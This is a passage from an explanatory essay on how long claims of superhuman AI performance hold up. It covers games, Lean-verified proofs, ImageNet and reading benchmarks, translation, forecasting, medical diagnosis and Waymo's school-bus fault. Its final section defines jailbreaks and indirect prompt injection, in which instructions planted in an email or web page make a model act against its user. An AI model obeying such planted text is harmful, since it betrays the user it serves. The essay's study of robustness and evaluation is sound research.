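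These totals would not show whether a player learned during the games. Mithraaaa, for example, might have started badly and improved. The developers have released recordings of the rated games, so other researchers could check. Mithraaaa won 67 games in all, so the program can be beaten. But it is better than the best humans in ordinary play, and the most persistent of them did not find a reliable way to beat it in 256 games.

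### What affects how long a claim lasts

The test conditions differed in ways that help explain the results:

| Program | Games | Won | Could opponents replay the same version? | Did they know it was a program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, private matches | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AlphaStar, public server | 90 | 61 | Only by chance | No |
| OpenAI Five, Arena | 7,257 | 7,215 | Yes | Yes |
| Generals.io program | 1,147 | 946 | Yes | Probably |

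Rematches give people time to learn, but they help only if the program has a weakness that people can notice and use. After OG lost to OpenAI Five, one of its players, N0tail, said that the team would surely win at least one game out of five. With 50 games, he thought, it would start winning "very very reliably." OG never got the chance to test this, but the success of the team that won ten games in the Arena makes his prediction plausible. In Generals.io, however, Mithraaaa played five times as many games as N0tail asked for and still lost most of them.

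Anonymity removes most of this opportunity. People who do not know they are playing a program have no reason to test it for a program's typical mistakes, and they cannot seek it out again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play." The secret was also hard to keep. After 50 games, players noticed that three accounts had each played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, so the company stopped that round of testing and began switching accounts regularly.

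Restricting a game helps a program, because opponents have fewer ways to lead it into unfamiliar situations. Before the match against OG, OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players, so OpenAI went back to 17. The claim to superhuman play therefore never covered the full game, where OpenAI Five would probably have lost to professionals. Restricting the program itself makes it easier to beat. AlphaStar won every game when it could see the whole map and act in very fast bursts, but only about two-thirds of its games once it had to use a camera and follow stricter limits, although it also faced different opponents.

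Access to a copy of the program may matter most. Local best response requires knowing what a poker program would do with every possible hand, which no opponent at a table could find out. The researchers who found the ring attack also needed a copy of KataGo. The people who played OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could learn only from the games. They found general weaknesses, such as poor responses to harassment, that only skilled players could exploit. The developers of the Generals.io program published their training code and trained the program in seven days on four graphics processors, so an attacker could build a similar program to practise on at modest cost. The developers report no such attack.

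Finally, someone has to want to find the weakness. Irpan expected every professional team to play OpenAI Five in the Arena, because a team that could beat it consistently would get a lot of publicity and one that failed could keep quiet about it. A small game with no large prizes attracts less effort. The Generals.io program has faced a few very persistent players but, as far as its developers report, nobody has tried to train an attacker against it, which is the method that exposed the weakness in KataGo.

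## Which claims of superiority have held, and why?

Claims of superhuman performance are most secure in games that researchers have solved, because a proof covers every possible opponent. Mathematical proofs found with AI are also secure, because people can check a proof without trusting the system that produced it. Chess engines have no such guarantee, but strong players have been trying to beat them for decades, and the tricks that once worked no longer do.

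### Checkers

Solving a game means working out the result when neither player makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

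Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, showing that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program can get at least a draw against any opponent with either colour, so its exploitability is zero.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers worked from both ends. Starting from positions with a single piece, they worked backwards until they had the result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until each line reached a position with a known result. To prove that a player can avoid losing, the researchers needed only one good move for that player at each turn, but had to consider every reply by the opponent. The forward search therefore covered only about 10^14 positions. The project began in 1989 and took 18 years, with a break of several years while computers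 improved.

Such a long computation could contain errors. Schaeffer and colleagues verified all their results and argued that one wrong position 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This supports the conclusion that the game is a draw but is less reassuring about the program, since an opponent who knew of a wrongly scored position could steer towards it.

In 1963 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player. Over the years people exaggerated this win, until some said, prematurely, that checkers was solved.

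The proof also established, as matches could not, that a perfect program would never have lost to Marion Tinsley, though it might not have beaten him. Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook, the program from Schaeffer's group, in 1992, but withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but nobody could show that it would have beaten Tinsley.

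*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, although it has about 20 million times as many positions.

### Limit hold'em

Poker is harder to solve because players cannot see each other's cards. Even perfect play guarantees a result only on average, because luck affects each hand. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) "essentially" solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes.

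Their program learned by playing against itself, as KataGo did, but on each of 1,579 passes it went through every decision in the game, so it learned from even the rarest positions. For each possible action, the program kept a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by choosing that action, and it reset negative totals to zero. It then chose actions in proportion to their totals. If betting had a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding 0, it would bet 75% of the time and call 25%. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

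The researchers calculated the strategy's exploitability over the whole game, so they did not rely on a trained attacker. A best response would win 0.000986 big blinds a hand against it.

To decide whether that was small enough, they imagined an opponent who knows the best response, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so they set the threshold at:

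1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds a hand

Below this threshold, the opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. At the exploitability Bowling and colleagues measured, the opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, but luck would typically move the total by about 39,000 in either direction, so the opponent would finish behind about 6% of the time.

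This guarantee does not extend to no-limit poker, where bet sizes are unrestricted. Lisý and Bowling attacked several no-limit programs, and even the least exploitable lost 3.3 big blinds a hand, more than 3,000 times as much.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that such a check covers every step, down to the basic rules of logic.

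Lean's users and developers certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. They answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena: whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker.

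Only people can settle the first question. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers being added to be zero. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.

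The fourth question had become more pressing in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. It passed Lean's official checker because of a bug. It also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the official checker's bug.

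In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and said he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in the official checker and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

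Lean's developers then found a more general fix than KataGo's developers had. They built a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a false proof. That proof rules out every programming mistake in the checker at once, whereas training KataGo on ring positions dealt with attacks as they turned up. Lean's logic is exact enough to allow such a proof, but nobody knows how to prove that a Go network judges every position correctly.

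De Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche still depends on other software. A bug in the compiler could make it fail, so the developers produced a second version in another programming language. The official checker also had to check the proof that con-leche is sound. The circularity is limited because a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still have to get past con-leche and several other checkers.

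All of them accepted Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

By contrast, a proof in ordinary prose depends on readers to find its mistakes. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

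### Results and behaviour

The Riemann proof would stand even if Claude failed at every other problem, because a claim about a finished result concerns one object, which people can examine for as long as they like. A claim about a system's behaviour covers every input it might meet, including inputs chosen by an opponent. KataGo's past wins are also finished results, and the ring attack did not undo any of them.

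Solving checkers meant that the claim of superiority could rest on a proof instead of on how a program had played. The strategy includes a reply to every move an opponent could make, so a proof that it is correct covers all future games.

The Riemann proof gives no such assurance about Claude's future work, nor does it establish that Claude is a better mathematician than the best humans. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and one success does not show how often it would succeed on other problems.

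A check in Lean also does not guarantee a correct or readable written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof it was meant to verify. The theorem stands, but the check does not show that the written argument is correct. The Riemann proof came without a readable account, so mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

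### Chess from Deep Blue to the present

Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. The claim that engines are better than every human is based on game results rather than a solution to chess.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 was weak evidence of superiority by itself. It won two games, lost one and drew three, according to Plus' *Practice makes perfect*. Kasparov drew a six-game match with another program, Deep Junior, in 2003. But engines kept improving, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. A member of the team behind Rybka, a rival engine, estimated that Rybka was probably about 100 rating points stronger than Deep Fritz, as quoted in *Rybka's immortal game*.

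For some years, strong players could still avoid losing to engines by playing what they called anti-computer chess. They locked the pawns together so that neither side could make progress, or built a fortress, a position that the other side cannot break into even with extra pieces. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's account of Hikaru Nakamura doing this in very fast online games. Nakamura gave up pieces to block the position, then drew under the 50-move rule, which applies when both players have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Because the engine was rated 300 points higher, his expected score was about 15%, so every draw raised his rating.

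He did better still against Rybka that year in a blitz game, where each player has only a few minutes. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how he let Rybka gain space until the position was completely blocked, then gave up both rooks. Rybka was far ahead on material but had no way through. It made a serious mistake by pushing a pawn to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke, and won in 271 moves.

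The trick resembles the ring attack in Go. The side with extra pieces nearly always wins, so an engine could rely heavily on counting them, but it could not search far enough ahead to find that the extra pieces were useless here.

Two improvements probably ended this. Faster computers and better search let engines look further ahead, which makes it easier to keep a position open. Engines also became better at evaluating blocked positions, especially once neural networks replaced hand-written rules. Stockfish, the leading engine, adopted a network in 2020. Engines can still misjudge some fortresses, but a human first has to reach one against an opponent that makes very few other mistakes.

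### Giving grandmasters extra pieces

Chess engines are now so strong that even grandmasters need a handicap for a close match. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas, has versions that start without some of their pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them, describes Nakamura's three matches against Leela in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The project has published other results in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

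| Human | What Leela gave up | Speed | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9½–4½ |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn |
| Liang, a grandmaster | Knight | Several speeds | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | Classical | 22–9 |
| Xiong, a grandmaster | Queen for a knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

Nakamura was the world number two. McShane (2025) remarks in *Man and machine* that two points out of 16 would be an achievement even without a handicap, when Nakamura would have been far weaker than the engine.

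These results depend heavily on how much time the players have. The Jerusalem players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and the strongest was an international master, one title below grandmaster. Kaufman estimates that with that much time, an international master would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster with an extra knight. The best players should therefore beat Leela in slow games if it starts without a knight.

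Still, the handicap gives humans an unusually good chance to exploit any weakness, and many have tried. Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. In Jerusalem, where prize money was offered, nobody won with a rook's advantage without playing at least 97% accurately, as measured by Stockfish. By contrast, Pelrine gave a Go program nine stones and won.

Jeffery Xiong's victory took more than a trick. Several other grandmasters had failed to win the $300 prize he was competing for. He lost more than he won on his first day but came back, and he credited practice against the version that starts without its queen. Kaufman reports that the games Leela lost lasted more than 70 moves on average. Leela often played for blocked positions in which its opponents could not see how to use their extra material, a tactic humans once used against engines.

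Players did find one habit they could use. When Leela is far behind, it will generally repeat moves and accept a draw, because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% with the handicap. But this only gives the human a draw from a winning position. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* records Kaufman's opinion that, in level games, the version built to play without a knight would beat any human every time, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games.

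### Why did chess lose its exploits when Go did not?

The claim has probably held up better in chess than in Go partly because chess players were looking for weaknesses in engines long before engines surpassed them, which gave developers years to work on blocked positions. Go programs had been stronger than professionals for several years before anyone found their weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

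Blocked positions are fairly common in ordinary chess, so developers and neural networks have plenty of examples of them. In Go, large rings of stones in danger of capture are much rarer.

Search may correct errors more easily in chess, where players usually have a few dozen legal moves, than in Go, where they have a few hundred. An early version of Leela played 44 very fast chess games against the grandmaster Andrew Tang and lost only one. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* estimates that Leela would have avoided one blunder by thinking for a quarter of a second. That is a single example, but in Go even very deep search often failed to save KataGo's ring-shaped groups of stones.

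Mistakes about fortresses in chess also tend to do less damage than mistakes about large rings of stones in Go. A chess engine that cannot break through a fortress usually gets a draw, and Rybka lost to Nakamura only because it played to avoid a draw. A Go program that loses a large ring almost always loses the game.

Chess engines may also have a comparable weakness that nobody has found. It took a trained attacker to reveal the ring in Go, and nobody appears to have published a similar success against a leading chess engine. Timbers and colleagues' failed attack on their own chess program is only weak evidence that no such weakness exists. Decades of play show that humans are very unlikely to find one unaided, but they might learn one from a machine, as Pelrine did in Go.

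## Do claims that rest on test scores or safety records last?

Outside games, an AI system rarely faces an opponent trying to beat it. A claim that it surpasses humans usually rests on a test score or a safety record, so critics examine the test, the answer key and the people the system was compared with. Some of the best-known claims were premature but came true a few years later.

### The 2015 claim about ImageNet

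ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects. In its annual competition, a system made five guesses for each photograph and scored an error if none matched the label. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for humans. The paper described this as the first result to surpass humans on the test.

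The human figure of 5.1% came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports results for two annotators. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. With only 1,500 images, the better annotator's error rate was uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction, which is much larger than Microsoft's margin of 0.16 points. Microsoft's result also came from combining six networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate set of images.

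Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and at least one of them was right on all but five. If an image counts as correct whenever either person got it right, the error rate is about 2.5%, half that of Microsoft's system. This overstates how well the pair would do together, because they would still have to work out which of them was right. But it suggests that people could do much better than a 5.1% error rate.

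The paper's subtitle was "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Their system could name species of birds and flowers that most people cannot, but it got 49% of letter openers wrong and made mistakes that people would not.

### New photographs

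By 2019 researchers had been tuning their systems on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected a fit to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this with 10,000 new photographs. They took them from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

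Every system did worse on the new images. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess, and from 96% to 90% with five. The winning systems of 2013 and 2014 had reached 89% and 93% on the original images with five guesses, so the drop from 96% to 90% was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Familiarity with the old images was probably not the cause. With one guess, the scores closely followed a straight line:

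new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The expected score on the new images was 57.5% for a system that scored 70% on the old ones and 68.6% for a system that scored 80%, so a ten-point lead grew to about 11 points. If researchers had merely been fitting their systems to the old test, the later systems' lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. They did not test people, who might also have found the new images harder.

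### A fuller comparison with people

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran that comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They first changed the scoring to allow one guess and accept any label that experts judged correct. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label, so if only the official label counted, a system with one guess could lose a point for naming a desk instead of the laptop on it. Allowing five guesses makes other questions too easy, because a system that recognises a turtle can name all five of ImageNet's turtle classes.

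Five of the researchers then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original test and half from the new one. They had trained for two months, could consult 100 examples of each class and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the classes apart. The labelling took each of them about 36 hours. The table gives the percentage each person or system got right.

| Labeller | All classes, original | All classes, new | Objects, original | Objects, new |
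|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes (best system) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the new photographs, none of the five people's scores changed by more than a percentage point, while the systems' scores fell by five to eight points. The people were also 3% to 9% better than the systems of early 2015, so even the weakest of them would have beaten the systems that had supposedly surpassed humans.

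People and machines had trouble with different things. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 systems in the study failed on the same 27 images, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups.

The study also had weaknesses. The labellers were researchers with an unusual amount of training, and three of them had seen the test images months earlier while correcting the labels. The other two, D and E, had not seen the images and still beat the best system on both sets.

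### The claim comes true

Two years later, the best systems had overtaken the best of those labellers. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes one leading system made on about 20,000 of the original photographs. In 298 cases, the system's answer was acceptable or arguable, or the official label was wrong. On the 1,000 original photographs that people had also labelled, another system, Greedy Soups, had a corrected score of 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for Human E.

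Greedy Soups led because it did better on animals and plants, scoring 98.4% against Human E's 95.4%. On objects, Human E was still slightly ahead, with 99.0% against 98.8%. The review probably helped the machines a little, since the panel rechecked the systems' mistakes but not every mistake the human made. The review also did not repeat the human comparison on the new photographs, where people had had their largest lead.

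Many of the remaining mistakes were also ones that people seldom make. The panel rated about 36% of Greedy Soups' errors as major, meaning that anyone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. The other system, for instance, called some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four leading systems had made major mistakes, and a newer system already got 42 of them right.

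By 2026, errors in the labels had become a larger problem than the systems' own mistakes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs normally used for testing and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Under the new labels, EVA-02, a system trained specifically for this kind of test, scored 91.4%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%. These scores can't be compared with the 2022 ones because the labels differ, and the paper gives no human score.

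Their figures imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for at least 1,300 images where that label was wrong. A system can learn a test's recurring errors from training data with the same errors. A person judging only from the photograph hasn't learned those errors, so wrong labels can favour the machine.

Wrong labels can also make a machine look worse than it is, especially on tests made up of images that earlier systems failed on. Such tests collect mislabelled images along with difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled. Part of that estimate depends on one volunteer's judgement.

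The human lead on hard images in 2026 should therefore be treated with some caution. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 sets of visual tasks, preferring sets that were still difficult for AI. They used the human scores reported by each test's makers.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Humans |
|---|---|---|
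| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 |

The 2015 claim is now true of the original ImageNet test as a whole, but more than ten years later, the broader claim that machines recognise things in pictures better than people do is still not established.

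### Reading comprehension

SQuAD, a test from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7% and humans scored 91.2% on a measure of how much an answer's words overlap with the expected ones.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang suspected that the systems were matching words more than understanding the text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added to each paragraph a distracting sentence that left the correct answer unchanged. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%, and every system was vulnerable.

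This warning came before the claims of superhuman reading. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score in January 2018, and by 2023 the best system beat it by 8.3 points on exact matches, according to Declerck and colleagues. The standard test contained no distracting sentences, so a system could top the rankings without learning to ignore them.

The human score was also lower than it should have been. Online workers had about 24 seconds for each question and had to select the shortest phrase that answered it. The test's makers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the correct answers. If that worker selected "in the tenth century" and the rest selected "the tenth century", the attempt was not an exact match. The score therefore measured both how well hurried people understood the paragraph and how often they chose the same words.

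SuperGLUE had similar problems. On one of its reading tasks, humans scored 81.8% and the best system 89.6%. People rarely get almost a fifth of simple true-or-false questions wrong, and Declerck and colleagues found mistakes in the answer key. In a question about what changes a moving object's motion, the key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false.

Systems can sometimes learn quirks of a test, or find other shortcuts. Several tests ask whether a second sentence follows from a first, and researchers found that systems did surprisingly well when shown only the second. The workers who wrote the questions had often produced false statements by adding a word such as "not", which gave the answer away. On another test, a system's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

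Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, or that humans were still better. Since then, the narrower claim that AI reads better than untrained online workers has become easy to defend. Volkov and colleagues report that models now routinely match or exceed such workers at labelling images, and they cite a study in which ChatGPT had already surpassed them at classifying text. All six models that Rasheed and colleagues tested also beat the reported human score for understanding documents and charts. We can't tell from any of these human scores whether the models beat careful readers.

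### Translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. The company defined parity as no significant difference between the scores bilingual raters gave the system's translations and the scores they gave professional translators' work. The raters judged one sentence at a time.

Two groups challenged the result within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same translations. The translators had no clear preference for accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Reading a single sentence hides some mistakes, such as translating a name two different ways or choosing a pronoun that does not fit the previous sentence.

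*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the Chinese articles were themselves translations from English, so the system was partly turning translated English back into English. Translations tend to use simpler and more predictable language than original writing. On articles originally written in Chinese, human translators were clearly better. Expert raters also saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts.

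Neither group found an error in Microsoft's statistics. The original raters could not tell the two sets of sentences apart, but this was much weaker evidence than the word "parity" implied.

### Forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a forecasting program called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o and searched for news before giving a probability. The researchers tested it on events whose outcomes they already knew and compared its answers with earlier predictions by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website.

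Testing a program on past events saves months of waiting, but it works only if the program cannot access the outcomes. Other forecasting researchers soon objected that this program could. Limiting a search to pages from before a certain date does not reliably keep out later news, because publishers update old pages. A language model's training data may also include the outcome. Even a few leaks can decide such a comparison, since a program with access to an outcome can give a probability close to 0 or 100%, while forecasters without it have to hedge.

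The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in ForecastBench, an ongoing test, by asking about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still more accurate than the best language model. But the models were improving quickly, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. So the 2024 claim was at best unproven when the researchers made it, though it may have been only slightly premature.

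### Medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, according to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

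The emergency cases are probably the better guide to ordinary practice. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, and a generalist who saw one in a hospital would normally call in a specialist. The physicians' 36% is therefore weak evidence of how a hospital team would have done. The system's lead on the emergency cases was smaller but still large, at 33 points compared with 47 on the journal cases.

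Test conditions can change the human score considerably. In an earlier version of this research, which Microsoft released in 2025, the physicians had to work without books, colleagues or search engines, and they solved only about 20% of the journal's cases. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the improvement, though the two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways.

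In a simulation, the answers to questions come from a case record. Real patients can forget things, leave them out or describe them badly, and a doctor has to decide what to look for during an examination. The study is good evidence that the system reasons better than generalists from the information in a case record, but it did not test how well it gets that information from a real patient.

High scores on medical tests can be misleading. A Microsoft team reported in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) that leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly even without the images. The models had evidently been getting many answers from the wording of the questions. Some models also changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order.

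Skill in one area of medicine also does not guarantee skill in another. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on tests of medical image understanding, compared with a reported 45.5 for humans. On microscope and pathology images it scored 23.8, compared with 82.0 for humans and 57.1 for a specialised system. Rasheed and colleagues observed that the general-purpose models could often find the right structures, such as cell nuclei, but had trouble telling one type from another.

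### Driving

Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is stronger evidence than a test score because it comes from hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. But its cars have repeatedly made a mistake that does not appear in crash figures.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. A fault in Waymo's software could cause a car to slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, as St-Pierre (2026) notes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées…*

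The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2025. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November, and in December it filed a formal recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

The update does not appear to have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA stated that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

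The query does not establish that the repair failed, and the regulator has not published the total number of incidents. More of them may have happened after the update partly because that period was longer or Waymo's cars were driving more. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and without a comparable rate for them, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more often.

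According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the fault did not show up in the crash record. Even if such incidents had led to crashes, the crash rate might have changed very little. Waymo's reported rate of 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles amounts to about three crashes in 271.3 million miles. Ten more would have raised the rate to about 0.05, still far below the human benchmark of 0.21.

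The claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver would therefore still hold despite a serious fault in how they respond to school buses. But a parent whose child takes the bus has reason to care about that fault. As with KataGo and the rings, the situation is rare enough to have little effect on the average, and the first repair seems to have been incomplete. Here, no attacker was needed to expose the fault, because Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses in normal driving.

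### Better human baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than a hundred published human baselines and found that many were too small or too poorly documented to support a meaningful comparison. It recommends that researchers decide which people the baseline should represent, recruit enough of them, and give them the same questions as the AI system, with comparable instructions and scoring. It also recommends that researchers report the uncertainty in their results.

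Developers are already starting to include some details about human baselines in their reports on dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

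Declerck and colleagues had also asked researchers to publish each person's answers, because the result of a comparison can depend on which human standard is used, and a single human score can hide that choice. On the original ImageNet photographs, the best system of 2020 scored 95.5%. The five people who took the same test averaged 95.2%, but three of them beat the system. The system was therefore superhuman only if the standard was the average trained person rather than the best one.

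Disclosure alone will not prevent premature claims. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues stated that the human score came from one annotator and 1,500 images, and they warned against reading too much into the result. The claim that machines had surpassed humans spread anyway, and no one published a fuller comparison for five years.

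## Do more capable language models have fewer exploitable weaknesses?

KataGo's strength at ordinary Go did not protect it from a trick that amateurs can avoid. Language models offer a broader test of whether strength removes such weaknesses, because companies release new models every few months and many people try to make them misbehave. Some attackers use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Others use indirect prompt injection, which plants hostile instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and can make the model act against its user.

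One hypothesis is that models become more robust as they become more capable, because better understanding should help a model detect attacks. Larger and newer models should then resist attacks better even without special defences, and equally capable models should be about equally robust. Another hypothesis is that developers have to work on robustness separately, by training models on attacks, adding filters and paying for tests. Equally capable models could then differ widely in robustness, and a single model might resist attacks well on the topics its developer worked on and badly on others.

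### Model size

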